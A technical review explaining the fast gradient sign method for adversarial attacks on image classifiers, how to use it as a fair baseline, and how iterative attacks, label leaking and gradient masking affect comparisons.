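# Gradient-sign attacks as baselines: how to compare adversarial attack methods fairly

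## Adversarial examples, perturbation limits and the gradient-sign attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Usually the input is a photograph and the model is an image classifier, a neural network that assigns each picture one of a fixed set of labels. For example, a person still sees a panda in the altered picture, but the classifier labels it "gibbon". An adversarial attack is the procedure that computes the alteration. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is one of the simplest attacks, and researchers who propose a more elaborate one often compare it with FGSM or a method closely based on it. Whether the comparison is meaningful depends on details that are easy to get wrong, including the definitions.

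The term "adversarial examples" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues. Spammers had been adding characters to emails to get past filters long before that, as Yuan, He and colleagues recount in *Adversarial Examples* (2017). The 2013 paper showed that surprisingly small changes could cause errors in networks that did excellently on ordinary test images. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would make a network assign a chosen wrong label. An exact search is too hard, so they approximated it with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation routine, trying different weights on the size of the change. This was slow, but they found adversarial examples for every sample on every network they studied. Random noise is far less effective. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, noise heavy enough to make the digits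 hardly readable still left 51% of them correctly classified, while adversarial changes about a sixteenth that size reduced accuracy to zero.

### Perturbation limits

A claim about adversarial examples is empty without a limit on the change, since anyone can get the label "gibbon" by pasting in a gibbon. Researchers call the change the perturbation and its largest permitted size epsilon (ε). They measure size in several ways, and two matter most here:

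- The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. With ε = 8 on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255, every pixel may move by up to 8 and none by more.
- The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance: square each pixel's change, add the squares, take the root.

Carlini and Wagner point out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) that no such distance perfectly matches what people find similar, and they decline to say which is best.

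Most papers rescale brightness to run from 0 to 1, so a limit of 8 becomes 8/255, about 0.031. *RobustBench* (2020), a public benchmark that ranks classifiers by how well they withstand attack, has helped make a few limits standard. *VanillaBench* (2026) takes its models from that ranking. It lists 98 models under an L-infinity limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 (tiny colour pictures in ten classes), 20 under an L2 limit of 0.5 on the same pictures, and 30 under an L-infinity limit of 4/255 on ImageNet (photographs in a thousand classes).

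These limits do not convert into one another. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 limit of 0.5. Studies that compare attacks may also allow larger changes than studies that compare models. For example, *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a survey and benchmark of more than a hundred attacks, sets the L-infinity limit at 16/255. A success rate is therefore almost impossible to interpret without its norm and epsilon.

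Some attacks search for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, as Szegedy and colleagues did, and are naturally scored by the average size of those perturbations. Others, including FGSM in its usual form, take the limit ε as given and try to cause an error within it, so the natural score is the share of inputs on which they succeed.

### What the attacker can reach, and how to count success

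In a white-box attack the attacker has the model and can compute its gradients, while in a black-box attack they have at most the model's outputs. An attacker without access to the model they want to fool, the victim, can use a transfer attack, in which they compute adversarial examples on a model they do have, the surrogate, and try them on the victim.

Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that adversarial examples computed for one model can also fool another, though the success rate varied. They computed adversarial digits for a small network with two hidden layers of 100 units and fed them to a network with layers of 200 units, which misclassified 6.6% of them. Somewhat stronger random noise caused no errors. Digits computed for a heavily regularised linear classifier, with perturbations more than twice as large, caused an error rate of 47% on the same 200-unit network.

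The two most common scores in the literature are robust accuracy and attack success rate. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack. Attack success rate is the share of tested inputs on which the attack succeeds, but papers differ on which inputs they count. Wang and colleagues count every adversarial example that the attacked model misclassifies. Others also require that the model classified the original input correctly. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues mention this discrepancy in a footnote to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019).

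An attack's success rate depends on whether it counts images the model already misclassified. Suppose a model classifies 800 of 1,000 clean images correctly, and after an attack it still classifies 300 of those 800 correctly and gets the other 200 images wrong, as before. Robust accuracy is 30%. The success rate is 70% over all the images but 62.5% over those the model originally classified correctly, because 200 of the 700 errors were there before the attack.

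Success also depends on the attacker's aim. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label and is usually harder.

### One step along the sign of the gradient

A classifier's loss is a number that measures how badly its output fits the correct label. Training adjusts the model's internal weights to lower the loss. FGSM leaves the weights alone and adjusts the picture to raise it. The gradient of the loss with respect to the picture gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. The attack is then a single line:

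x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

Here x is the original picture, y its correct label, f the model, L the loss and ∇ₓ L the gradient of the loss with respect to x. The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 if it is positive, −1 if it is negative and 0 if it is zero. Computing the formula takes one forward pass and one backward pass through the network. This pair of passes, called a gradient evaluation, is the usual unit for measuring how much computation an attack uses.

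Take a picture of three grey pixels on the 0-to-255 scale, with ε = 8 and some invented gradients:

| Pixel value | Gradient | Sign | After the step | After clipping | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | +0.002 | +1 | 128 | 128 | +8 |
| 250 | +0.7 | +1 | 258 | 255 | +5 |
| 3 | −0.04 | −1 | −5 | 0 | −3 |

The gradient at the middle pixel is 350 times that at the top pixel, yet both get the same step. If the loss is roughly linear over this short distance, taking the full step at every pixel increases the loss as much as the L-infinity limit allows. Clipping then brings 258 and −5 back into the valid brightness range. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes clipping as part of the method in practice, though the basic formula omits it. The clipped picture is still at an L-infinity distance of exactly 8 from the original.

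A targeted attack replaces y in the formula with the desired wrong label and subtracts the step instead of adding it, so that the loss for that label goes down. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) presents this version alongside the untargeted one.

### What the method was for

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced FGSM as part of an argument that adversarial examples arise because networks behave too linearly, so that tiny changes to very many pixels add up to a large change in the output. Earlier speculation had blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. If the paper's explanation is right, a crude attack that treats the network as linear should be very effective.

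With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, the gradient-sign attack made a simple linear classifier get 99.9% of the altered digits wrong, and a maxout network, a type of deep network popular at the time, got 89.4% wrong. With ε = 0.1 on CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network got 87.15% wrong. The panda image that was misclassified as a gibbon needed an ε of only 0.007. An ε of 0.25 is a quarter of the whole brightness range, which would be plainly visible in a photograph. Goodfellow and colleagues defended this value by arguing that MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or blank, and that people can read the altered digits without difficulty.

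FGSM was also meant for use in training. Szegedy and colleagues had already suggested mixing adversarial examples into a network's training data, but L-BFGS took too much computation to run repeatedly during training. FGSM made this practical. Adversarial training with FGSM lowered a maxout network's error on ordinary MNIST digits from 0.94% to 0.84%, and a larger network reached an average of 0.78%. The larger network's error on FGSM examples was 17.9%, compared with 89.4% for the same kind of network without adversarial training. Because this test used the same attack as the training, it gives little idea of how the network would perform against a different one.

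Neither purpose required finding the smallest possible perturbation, and Carlini and Wagner stress that FGSM "was designed to be *fast*, rather than optimal". They tested attacks on an ImageNet classifier, searching for the smallest ε at which each one worked, and found that FGSM's performance depended heavily on the attacker's aim. When any wrong label would do, FGSM succeeded on every image with an average ε of 0.004, which is about one brightness level and no larger than their own much more elaborate L-infinity attack needed. When the attack had to produce a randomly chosen label, FGSM succeeded 2% of the time and their attack 100%.

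### Judging a model and judging an attack

So is FGSM a bad attack? That depends on which of two quite different questions a researcher is asking.

To measure how robust a model is, a researcher needs the strongest attack available, because any attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. If an attack leaves 40% of the images correctly classified, the model's true robust accuracy is at most 40%, and a better attack may lower that bound to zero. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend scoring a model image by image, counting an image as safe only if every attack in the collection fails on it. Adding a weak attack to the collection does no harm, but using one alone can make the model look much more robust than it is.

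Defensive distillation, a training method meant to make networks more robust, had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then built stronger attacks and found adversarial examples for 100% of the images they tried, which showed that the earlier attacks had missed examples that existed. For this reason, *RobustBench* relies on AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of attacks, and also invites outsiders to submit attacks tailored to particular models. Carlini and colleagues, including Goodfellow himself, write that FGSM was never a strong attack for evaluating robustness and that no evaluation should use it alone.

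The other question is "is this new attack better?" Now the models, the images and the limit stay fixed while the attack varies, and what the researcher needs is a simple attack to beat. A success rate of 95% is no achievement if one gradient step gets 94% on the same images. Here simplicity is an asset, because whatever the new attack gains over the simple one is the most that its extra machinery can claim credit for. (It may not deserve even that much, if the new attack also had more computation. A matched baseline is a simple attack that gets the same computation and the same auxiliary techniques as its rival.)

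An appendix to the 2014 paper already contains an argument of this kind. Other researchers had used evolutionary algorithms to produce meaningless images that a network labels with high confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues instead started from random noise and took one gradient step towards the desired class. On CIFAR-10, each attempt succeeded 75.3% of the time on average across the ten classes, and 24.7% of the time for airplanes, the hardest class. A handful of attempts could therefore replace tens of thousands of generations of evolution. They called the evolutionary approach "overkill", though they allowed that ImageNet might still require it. The comparison was not quite even, because their method needs the network's gradient, while evolution selects images using only the network's confidence. Still, the simple attack was a useful baseline, because it left supporters of the more complicated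 method to show that the complexity was needed.

There has been no shortage of complicated ones since. The most basic addition is repetition: I-FGSM takes many small gradient-sign steps in place of one large one, and PGD, in its L-infinity form, does the same from a random starting point. Wang and colleagues sort the attacks designed for transfer into six families, according to what they add or change:

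- Gradient-based attacks rework the gradient before each step, for instance with momentum, a running sum of past gradients.
- Input-transformation attacks alter the picture before computing the gradient, so that the surrogate receives varied versions of it.
- Attacks with a new objective replace the standard loss, often with one that disturbs the network's internal features.
- Model-related attacks change how signals or gradients pass through the surrogate.
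- Ensemble attacks use several surrogates at once.
- Generation-based attacks train a separate network to produce the perturbations.

*Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes I-FGSM, a descendant of FGSM, as the common foundation of transfer attacks. When Wang and colleagues tested methods from each family of these attacks under the same settings, some failed to beat established baselines. They concluded that some of the original comparisons may not have been fair.

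## Why one gradient-sign step is an informative reference

FGSM is a good baseline because, for one class of models, a single gradient evaluation is enough to find the most damaging perturbation within the limit. Real networks fall outside that class, and the amount by which a more elaborate attack beats FGSM gives some indication of how far outside they are.

### Deriving the step

Write δ for the perturbation, g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, and n for the number of pixel values. Over a short enough distance the loss is roughly linear:

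L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

The attacker wants the sum on the right to be as large as possible while no δᵢ exceeds ε in size. The L-infinity limit applies to each pixel value separately, so moving one value uses up none of the allowance for the others, and the attacker can maximise each term by itself. The most that gᵢδᵢ can reach is ε|gᵢ|, with δᵢ = +ε where gᵢ is positive and −ε where it is negative. Together these choices are δ = ε · sign(g), which is FGSM, and the loss rises by

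ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|) = ε‖g‖₁

where ‖g‖₁, the L1 norm, is the sum of the absolute values.

The sign therefore comes from the choice of norm. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) prove in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that, in general, each way of measuring the perturbation has its own best step. Under an L2 limit, the best step points along the gradient and gains ε‖g‖₂, where ‖g‖₂ is the gradient's ordinary length. If the limit applies to the sum of all the changes, the best step puts the entire change on the pixel value with the largest gradient.

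### The case where nothing does better

Logistic regression with two classes is a simple classifier. It computes a score w·x + b from the picture x and predicts one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. Let y be +1 or −1 according to the correct class, so the margin y(w·x + b) is positive when the model is right. The loss is log(1 + e^(−margin)), which rises as the margin falls.

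When the classifier's score is linear with weights w, a perturbation within the limit can lower the margin by at most ε‖w‖₁, and FGSM lowers it by exactly that amount. FGSM therefore finds an adversarial example whenever the margin is smaller than ε‖w‖₁, and none exists within the limit when the margin is larger. FGSM is optimal here even though the loss is curved, because the loss is computed from a linear score. It also remains optimal with clipping, because each pixel still moves as far as its allowed range permits in the direction that lowers the margin.

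Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on the original digits and 99% on FGSM versions with ε = 0.25. The model would have classified the remaining 1% or so correctly under any other attack with the same limit, however much computation the attack used.

So if a new white-box attack beats FGSM on some network at the same ε, the improvement must come from how the network differs from this two-class linear case. But a tie with FGSM does not show that the network is nearly linear, because the new attack may be poor.

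### Why this is not exact with many classes

With ten classes, an input can be misclassified in nine ways, and FGSM does not target any particular one. Suppose each class has its own linear score. To make class A overtake the correct class, the attacker should follow the difference between A's weights and the correct class's weights. The gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss is an average of these differences over all the wrong classes, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. The sign of this average can be a worse attack direction than the sign of the difference for a single wrong class.

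In an invented example with two pixels and ε = 1, classes A and B both trail the correct class by 3 points. Raising the first pixel by 1 brings A 3 points closer and pushes B back by 2. Raising the second by 1 brings B 3 points closer and pushes A back by 2. Since A and B are equally probable, the averaged gradient is positive at both pixels, so FGSM raises both. Each class gains only 1 point, and the attack fails. An attacker who targets only A would raise the first pixel and lower the second, so that A gains 5 points and beats the correct class by 2.

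Goodfellow and colleagues observed that usually no single perturbation aligns with the weights of every class. For a linear model, solving this problem takes little computation. The attacker takes one sign step towards each wrong class, using the difference between that class's score and the true class's score as the loss. If an adversarial example exists within the limit, one of these steps finds one. Yuan and colleagues point out that targeted and untargeted attacks are equivalent when there are only two classes, so the problem doesn't arise in that case.

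### Random noise is the control below FGSM

If FGSM makes a model misclassify 60% of a set of images, the attack may have found a damaging direction, or the model may fail under any perturbation of that size. We can distinguish these explanations by replacing the sign of each gradient entry with a random sign, so that every pixel value moves by +ε or −ε with equal probability. The random perturbation has the same L-infinity size as the FGSM perturbation and, if no gradient entry is zero, the same L2 size, so the two differ only in direction.

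In the linear approximation the average effect of such noise on the loss is zero, because every pixel is as likely to help as to hurt. The effects mostly cancel, leaving a standard deviation of ε‖g‖₂, while FGSM gains ε‖g‖₁. The ratio of the two norms is FGSM's advantage:

- If all n gradient entries have equal size, the ratio is √n. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so FGSM's effect is about 55 times the standard deviation of the noise.
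- If the entries follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, the ratio is about √(2n/π), or 44 for the same image.
- If only one entry differs from zero, the ratio is 1, and a coin toss does as well as FGSM half the time.

FGSM's advantage comes from adding up many small effects, so it grows with the number of inputs, n. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that FGSM's effect on a linear model grows in proportion to n. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected this to √n, because networks with more inputs usually start training with smaller weights. They proved the √n growth for a wide range of networks before training and found in experiments that it persisted afterwards, though strong regularisation weakened it.

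Two earlier papers reached similar conclusions for linear classifiers by comparing how large a perturbation must be to change the label. In an example with 2,500 inputs, *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) reports that random noise must be at least 15 times as large as an adversarial perturbation. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) also covers an intermediate case, where the attacker may choose the best direction within a randomly chosen subspace. If that subspace has 1% of the full number of dimensions, the perturbation needs to be only about ten times as large as the smallest adversarial one. For a CIFAR-10 image, the attacker would be combining only about 31 random directions, so even a little freedom to choose the direction helps greatly.

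When judging a defence, Carlini and colleagues recommend running the noise test with at least 10,000 random draws for each image and checking that noise succeeds less often than the white-box attacks. Even the best of 10,000 draws from a normal distribution is only about 3.9 standard deviations above the mean, so on a roughly linear model with 3,072 inputs it would achieve less than a tenth of what FGSM achieves with one gradient. If noise succeeds more often than the white-box attacks, something is probably wrong with the gradients or the code.

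Goodfellow and colleagues also used random noise as a control in training. A maxout network trained on digits with random ±ε noise still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, compared with 89.4% after ordinary training and 17.9% after training on FGSM examples. Training on perturbations of the right size helped very little when their directions were random.

### How linear are real networks?

The success of an attack that needs little compute was the original, indirect evidence that deep networks are close enough to linear. The 2014 error rates, shown here with the models' confidence in their wrong answers, are best read as historical results.

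| Model | Images | ε | Error under FGSM | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax (linear scores, ten classes) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Shallow RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

Unlike the other models, the RBF network is far from linear and responds strongly only to inputs near stored templates. Its lower error rate fits the theory, but it could also mean that FGSM missed adversarial examples that a better attack would have found. The paper reports no stronger attack on the same images, so we cannot tell how close FGSM came to the best possible result. These results would also make a poor baseline today, because an attack can improve on 99.9% by at most 0.1 percentage points. The CIFAR-10 limit is also not comparable with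 a limit of 8/255, because it applies to preprocessed pixels with a standard deviation of roughly 0.5.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the linearity assumption. Many networks consist of units that make the whole function piecewise linear, meaning it is exactly linear within each small region and has a kink at every boundary. They computed every kink on the straight line between an image and its FGSM version. There would be none if the linear explanation held strictly, but they found many. The line towards the FGSM image also tended to be more broken up than a line in a random direction, with a median ratio of 1.36 in one set of results for normally trained networks. The gradient along the line to the FGSM image differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250% on average, and they concluded that the linear explanation's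 basic assumption is false.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found more support for the linear approximation. In their experiments, the linear term accounted for most of the damage from attacks, and predictions based on it closely matched the actual results.

I-don't-need-exactness is roughly how the two results fit together.

FGSM can work even if the gradient changes along the step, provided enough of its signs stay the same. If the gradient tripled in length without changing direction, the usual definition would count that as a 200% error, but the best step would be unchanged. So one step can still easily fool a network that badly violates the strict assumption of a constant gradient, although it can also fail when the loss is sharply curved. Sotoudeh and Thakur found up to five times fewer linear pieces in networks trained to resist attack, which suggests that FGSM may come closer to the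 best possible attack on those networks than on ordinary ones.

### Does the sign throw away useful information?

A gradient-sign step changes a pixel with a tiny gradient as much as a pixel with a huge one. Cheng, Song and colleagues (2021) argue in *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* that this is wasteful, because taking the sign makes the step deviate from the gradient, which is the direction of steepest increase. For a two-pixel gradient of (0.5, 0.1), the angle between the step and the gradient is 33.7 degrees.

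But "steepest" here means steepest per unit of L2 distance, and the limit is on L-infinity distance. In the same example, the sign step increases the loss by (0.5 + 0.1)ε = 0.6ε. A step of equal L2 length along the gradient would increase it by 0.72ε, but it would move the first pixel by 1.39ε, which exceeds the limit of ε. After clipping, the increase is 0.53ε. By the derivation above, a single raw-gradient step within the limit cannot increase a linear loss by more than the sign step does.

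Cheng and colleagues did not test a single step. They replaced the sign in iterative attacks with ten small steps and a limit of 16 on the 0-to-255 scale. Each step is a tenth of the limit, so a pixel with a large gradient can move several times as far as usual before it hits the boundary. Their fixed-scale version gives the raw gradient the same L2 length as the sign step. Their adaptive version picks the length by a setting K. On the surrogate models themselves every variant succeeded nearly 100% of the time, so the comparison rests on transfer to other models. Averaging their individual results over all pairs of surrogate and victim gives these success rates, in per cent:

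| Update | Ordinary victims | Ordinary victims, with momentum | Adversarially trained victims | Adversarially trained victims, with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 27.7 | 56.6 | 10.5 | 21.8 |
| Raw gradient, fixed scale | 37.5 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 25.2 |
| Raw gradient, adaptive scale | 46.5 | 60.0 | 19.5 | 24.1 |

Without momentum, the raw gradient clearly helps. With momentum, the fixed-scale version does slightly worse than the sign on ordinary victim models and about 3 points better on adversarially trained ones. Cheng and colleagues attribute the weak result to clipping. By the tenth step, the L-infinity limit cut off 15% of the pixel changes with momentum, compared with 0.8% without it. This is expected from the derivation, since the raw gradient has an advantage only while pixel changes can still grow within the limit.

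All the attacks obeyed the same L-infinity limit, but their perturbations differed in L2 size. With one surrogate and no momentum, the average L2 size was 20.2 for the sign, 18.5 for the fixed-scale version and 34.9 for the adaptive version. The fixed-scale gain therefore does not come from larger L2 perturbations, but much of the adaptive gain may. (The adaptive figure was measured with K = 12,000, whereas the success rates for ordinary victims use K = 120,000, so it may not describe quite the same attack.) Cheng and colleagues also tuned K, a setting the sign does not have, by trying values across its whole range and comparing success on the same victim models that appear in their results.

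Which attack method looks better can depend on what the experimenter holds equal. In *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020) ran targeted white-box attacks on 1,000 ImageNet pictures and counted the steps needed to reach the target label. When they multiplied both kinds of update by the same constant, the sign update needed 80 steps on average and the raw gradient 114. When they fixed the summed absolute change at each step, the sign update needed 116 and the raw gradient 55. This reversal is expected because a limit on the sum favors updates that concentrate on a few sensitive pixels. The sign update spreads its changes evenly, so its largest change to any pixel was much smaller.

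Wang and colleagues include the one-step comparison that Cheng and colleagues left out, though for a different replacement, an iterative attack that keeps the sign but weights each pixel's step according to the size of its gradient. Averaged over the models other than the surrogate, its success rate was 25.7%, compared with 21.7% for plain I-FGSM and 28.7% for FGSM. Weighting by gradient size improved on I-FGSM, but by less than taking one full step did.

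### One gradient and nothing to tune

Once the model, images, loss and ε are fixed, basic FGSM has no step size, number of steps, random start or stopping rule to choose. A researcher therefore cannot make a new attack look good by tuning it carefully and leaving FGSM on poor settings. FGSM also needs only one gradient evaluation per image, so it is practical to run almost anywhere. Yuan and colleagues suggest that for tasks requiring very heavy computation, such as reinforcement learning, a one-time attack may be the only feasible kind.

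Other researchers can therefore reproduce an FGSM result closely, provided that the original paper states the pixel scale on which ε applies, the label used in the loss, and whether the attack clips the result. The formula also needs checking, because some one-step attacks have names similar to FGSM's. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists two, "Fast Gradient L2" and "Fast Gradient L-infinity", which divide the gradient by its L2 or L-infinity norm instead of taking its sign. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a widely known attack library, also prints the FGSM formula without the sign. Anyone who implemented that formula literally with ε = 8 would move a pixel whose gradient is 0.002 by 0.016 of a brightness level, whereas FGSM would move it by 8 levels.

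## Where one step fails and what iteration adds

FGSM uses only the gradient at the original image. If the gradient changes sign at some pixels partway through the step, the rest of the step at those pixels lowers the loss that the attack is meant to raise. This can make the attack fail completely, even on an image with only two pixels.

### A two-pixel example

Suppose that a two-class model's margin depends on the changes a and b to two pixels:

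m = 1 − 2a − b + 3ab

The attack succeeds when m is negative, and each pixel may move by at most 1 in either direction. At the original picture, where a and b are both zero, raising either pixel lowers the margin, so the gradient-sign step raises both. If it raises both by t, the margin becomes

1 − 3t + 3t²

The margin falls to 0.25 at t = 0.5, then rises back to its starting value of 1 at t = 1. It is never negative, so no single sign step works, whatever its size.

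The trouble comes from the term 3ab, which is negligible while both changes are small and cancels all the progress when both are large. An attacker who takes steps of 0.25 and recomputes the gradient each time can get around it:

| Step | Direction of a | Direction of b | a | b | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | up | up | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.4375 |
| 2 | up | up | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
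| 3 | up | down | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.1875 |
| 4 | up | down | 1 | 0 | −1 |

After two steps, raising b further would increase the margin, so the sign for b flips and the attack succeeds at the third step. If the attack continued to the eighth step, b would fall to −1 and the margin to −3, the lowest value within the limit.

The example also shows that a larger limit can make FGSM weaker. With ε = 0.5 it lowers the margin to 0.25, and with ε = 1 it achieves nothing. This can't happen to an ideal attacker, who can always reuse a smaller perturbation. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports a mild case on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. When the attack took one sign step towards the class to which the model gave the lowest probability, accuracy rose from 27.2% at ε = 8 to 29.5% at ε = 16.

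### Small steps: I-FGSM

I-FGSM repeats the FGSM formula with a smaller step size α:

xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xₖ), y)))

The clipping keeps every pixel within ε of its original value and inside the valid brightness range. Kurakin and colleagues moved each pixel by one brightness level per step and used 10 steps for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16. On an ordinary Inception v3 with ε = 16, the error rate was 65% under FGSM and 78% under I-FGSM. It rose to 100%, to the nearest per cent, when they iterated towards a single target class, the least likely one.

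Iterating here takes 20 gradient evaluations instead of one and adds two settings that a researcher can get wrong, the step size α and the number of steps. Ten steps of half a brightness level can't move any pixel by more than 5 levels, however large ε is. Steps that are too long also fail. In the two-pixel example with α = 1, I-FGSM starts at (0, 0) and alternates between that point and (1, 1) forever.

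### Random starts: PGD

PGD's random start helps when the gradient at the original picture is a poor guide. In the two-pixel example, one full-size sign step always fails from the original picture, but it succeeds about 48% of the time from a starting point drawn uniformly from the permitted square. With ten independent starts, at least one succeeds 99.8% of the time.

Each restart requires another full run of the attack. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, tested their models with 50 steps from each of 10 starting points, or up to 500 gradient evaluations per image. Carlini and colleagues also recommend at least 10 starting points, and report that random starts can reduce the distortion an attack needs by 10%. Because I-FGSM and PGD are nearly identical apart from the random start, Carlini and colleagues see little use in running both on the same model.

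### An adaptive step size: APGD

PGD still needs someone to choose the step size. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, criticise it for keeping that size fixed, for ignoring how many steps remain, and for carrying on regardless of whether the loss is still rising. Their replacement, APGD, follows a rule:

1. Start with a step size of 2ε, long enough to cross the whole permitted range.
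2. Check progress at points that come closer together as the run goes on. In a run of 100 steps, the checks come at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.
3. Halve the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the previous check raised the loss. Halve it too if the best loss has not improved since then and the previous check left the step size unchanged.
4. After halving, go back to the perturbation with the highest loss so far and continue from there.

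APGD also adds momentum, giving the new step a weight of 0.75 and the previous move a weight of 0.25. For simplicity, the two-pixel example applies the halving rule without momentum. Steps of size 2 and then 1 make no progress, but after the second halving the attack moves to (0.5, 0.5), then to (1, 0), and succeeds.

APGD needs one gradient evaluation per step, like PGD. But the attacker must fix the number of steps in advance, because the timing of the checks depends on it. A run planned for 1,000 steps explores for longer, so its loss rises more slowly at first than in a run planned for 100.

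Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models trained to resist L-infinity attacks, using the same number of steps for every attack. With the usual cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. The models' average robust accuracy was 54.00% under APGD and 54.84% under the PGD version that most often did best (lower means a stronger attack). The gain is modest, although in practice nobody would know beforehand which of the six to pick.

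Changing the loss mattered more. When Croce and Hein ran the same version of PGD with a loss equal to the highest wrong-class score minus the correct-class score, average robust accuracy fell to 50.42%. So if an attack introduces both a new step rule and a new loss, most of its improvement could come from the loss.

### Label leaking

Iteration matters even more on models trained on one-step attacks. Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 on a mixture of clean pictures and FGSM examples. The model then classified 76.6% of clean pictures correctly and 88.7% of FGSM pictures with ε = 8. The attack failed, raising accuracy by 12 points instead of lowering it.

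They call this label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, so the perturbation carries information about that label, which the network can learn to recognise. By their definition, a label has leaked if the model correctly classifies the adversarial picture made with the true label but misclassifies one made without it. The effect vanished when they trained and tested with steps towards the least likely class, which do not use the true label. Accuracy was then 77.3% on clean pictures and 73.4% at ε = 8. The effect also vanished with iterative attacks, presumably because their perturbations are more varied and harder to predict.

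Kurakin and colleagues also found label leaking in the MNIST classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues had trained on FGSM examples. At ε = 0.3 it affected 79 of 10,000 test digits, too few to notice among the errors the attack caused. They recommend replacing the true label in FGSM with the model's most likely label. Anyone who uses FGSM as a baseline on an adversarially trained model should therefore state which label it used, since true-label FGSM may cause fewer errors than leaving the images unchanged.

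### Gradient masking

A model trained on one-step attacks can still fail against iterative ones, even when the attacks don't use the true label. Kurakin and colleagues trained a model on steps towards the least likely class, and it kept an accuracy of 73.9% under the same one-step attack at ε = 16. Under the iterative version, its accuracy fell to 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for a model without adversarial training.

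*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin et al., 2017) explains how this happens. One-step training minimizes the loss on examples from the one-step attack. A network can achieve a low loss by becoming robust, or by curving its loss surface near each image so that the gradient there points in a direction useless to the attack. In the second case, called gradient masking, adversarial examples still exist but the one-step attack misses them.

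They compared an ordinary Inception v3 with the adversarially trained one, using pixel changes of up to 16/256. All the attacks aimed at the least likely class:

| Attack | Gradient evaluations | Error, ordinary model (%) | Error, one-step-trained model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One full step | 1 | 69.6 | 26.6 |
| Random half-step, then a half-step along the sign | 1 | 80.0 | 64.8 |
| Two half-steps along the sign | 2 | 86.3 | 58.3 |
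| One full step computed on Inception v4 | 1 | 43.8 | 36.3 |

Both models misclassify about 22% of clean pictures, so one step barely raises the adversarially trained model's error. But if the attacker first moves each pixel half the distance in a random direction, the error rises to 64.8%. This is higher than the error from two gradient steps, so a random first half-step worked better than one that followed the gradient at the original picture. The transfer attack in the last row also causes more errors than the one-step attack, even though it doesn't use the trained model's gradients.

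Other measurements fit this explanation. The average cosine similarity between one-step and multi-step perturbations was 0.13 on the ordinary model and only 0.02 on the trained one (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular). The trained model's gradients were also larger on average, so a flat loss does not explain why the one-step attack failed.

Tramèr and colleagues propose ensemble adversarial training as a remedy. It generates some of the training examples on other, fixed models, whose gradients the network being trained cannot change. This reduced the masking, and an attack with two gradient steps was again stronger than the random start followed by a single step. However, the method mainly protected against transfer attacks, and the models were still not robust to white-box iterative attacks.

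### Catastrophic overfitting

Masking can set in very suddenly. Wong and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at ε = 8/255 and found that robust accuracy under PGD could collapse to zero within a couple of passes over the training data. They named this catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy on clean pictures gives no hint of it:

| Training method | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) | Training time (minutes) |
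|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original picture | 85.18 | 0.00 | 12.37 |
| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.14 | 38.86 | 7.89 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32 | 44.01 | 12.33 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81 | 46.06 | 12.17 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05 | 0.00 | 12.06 |
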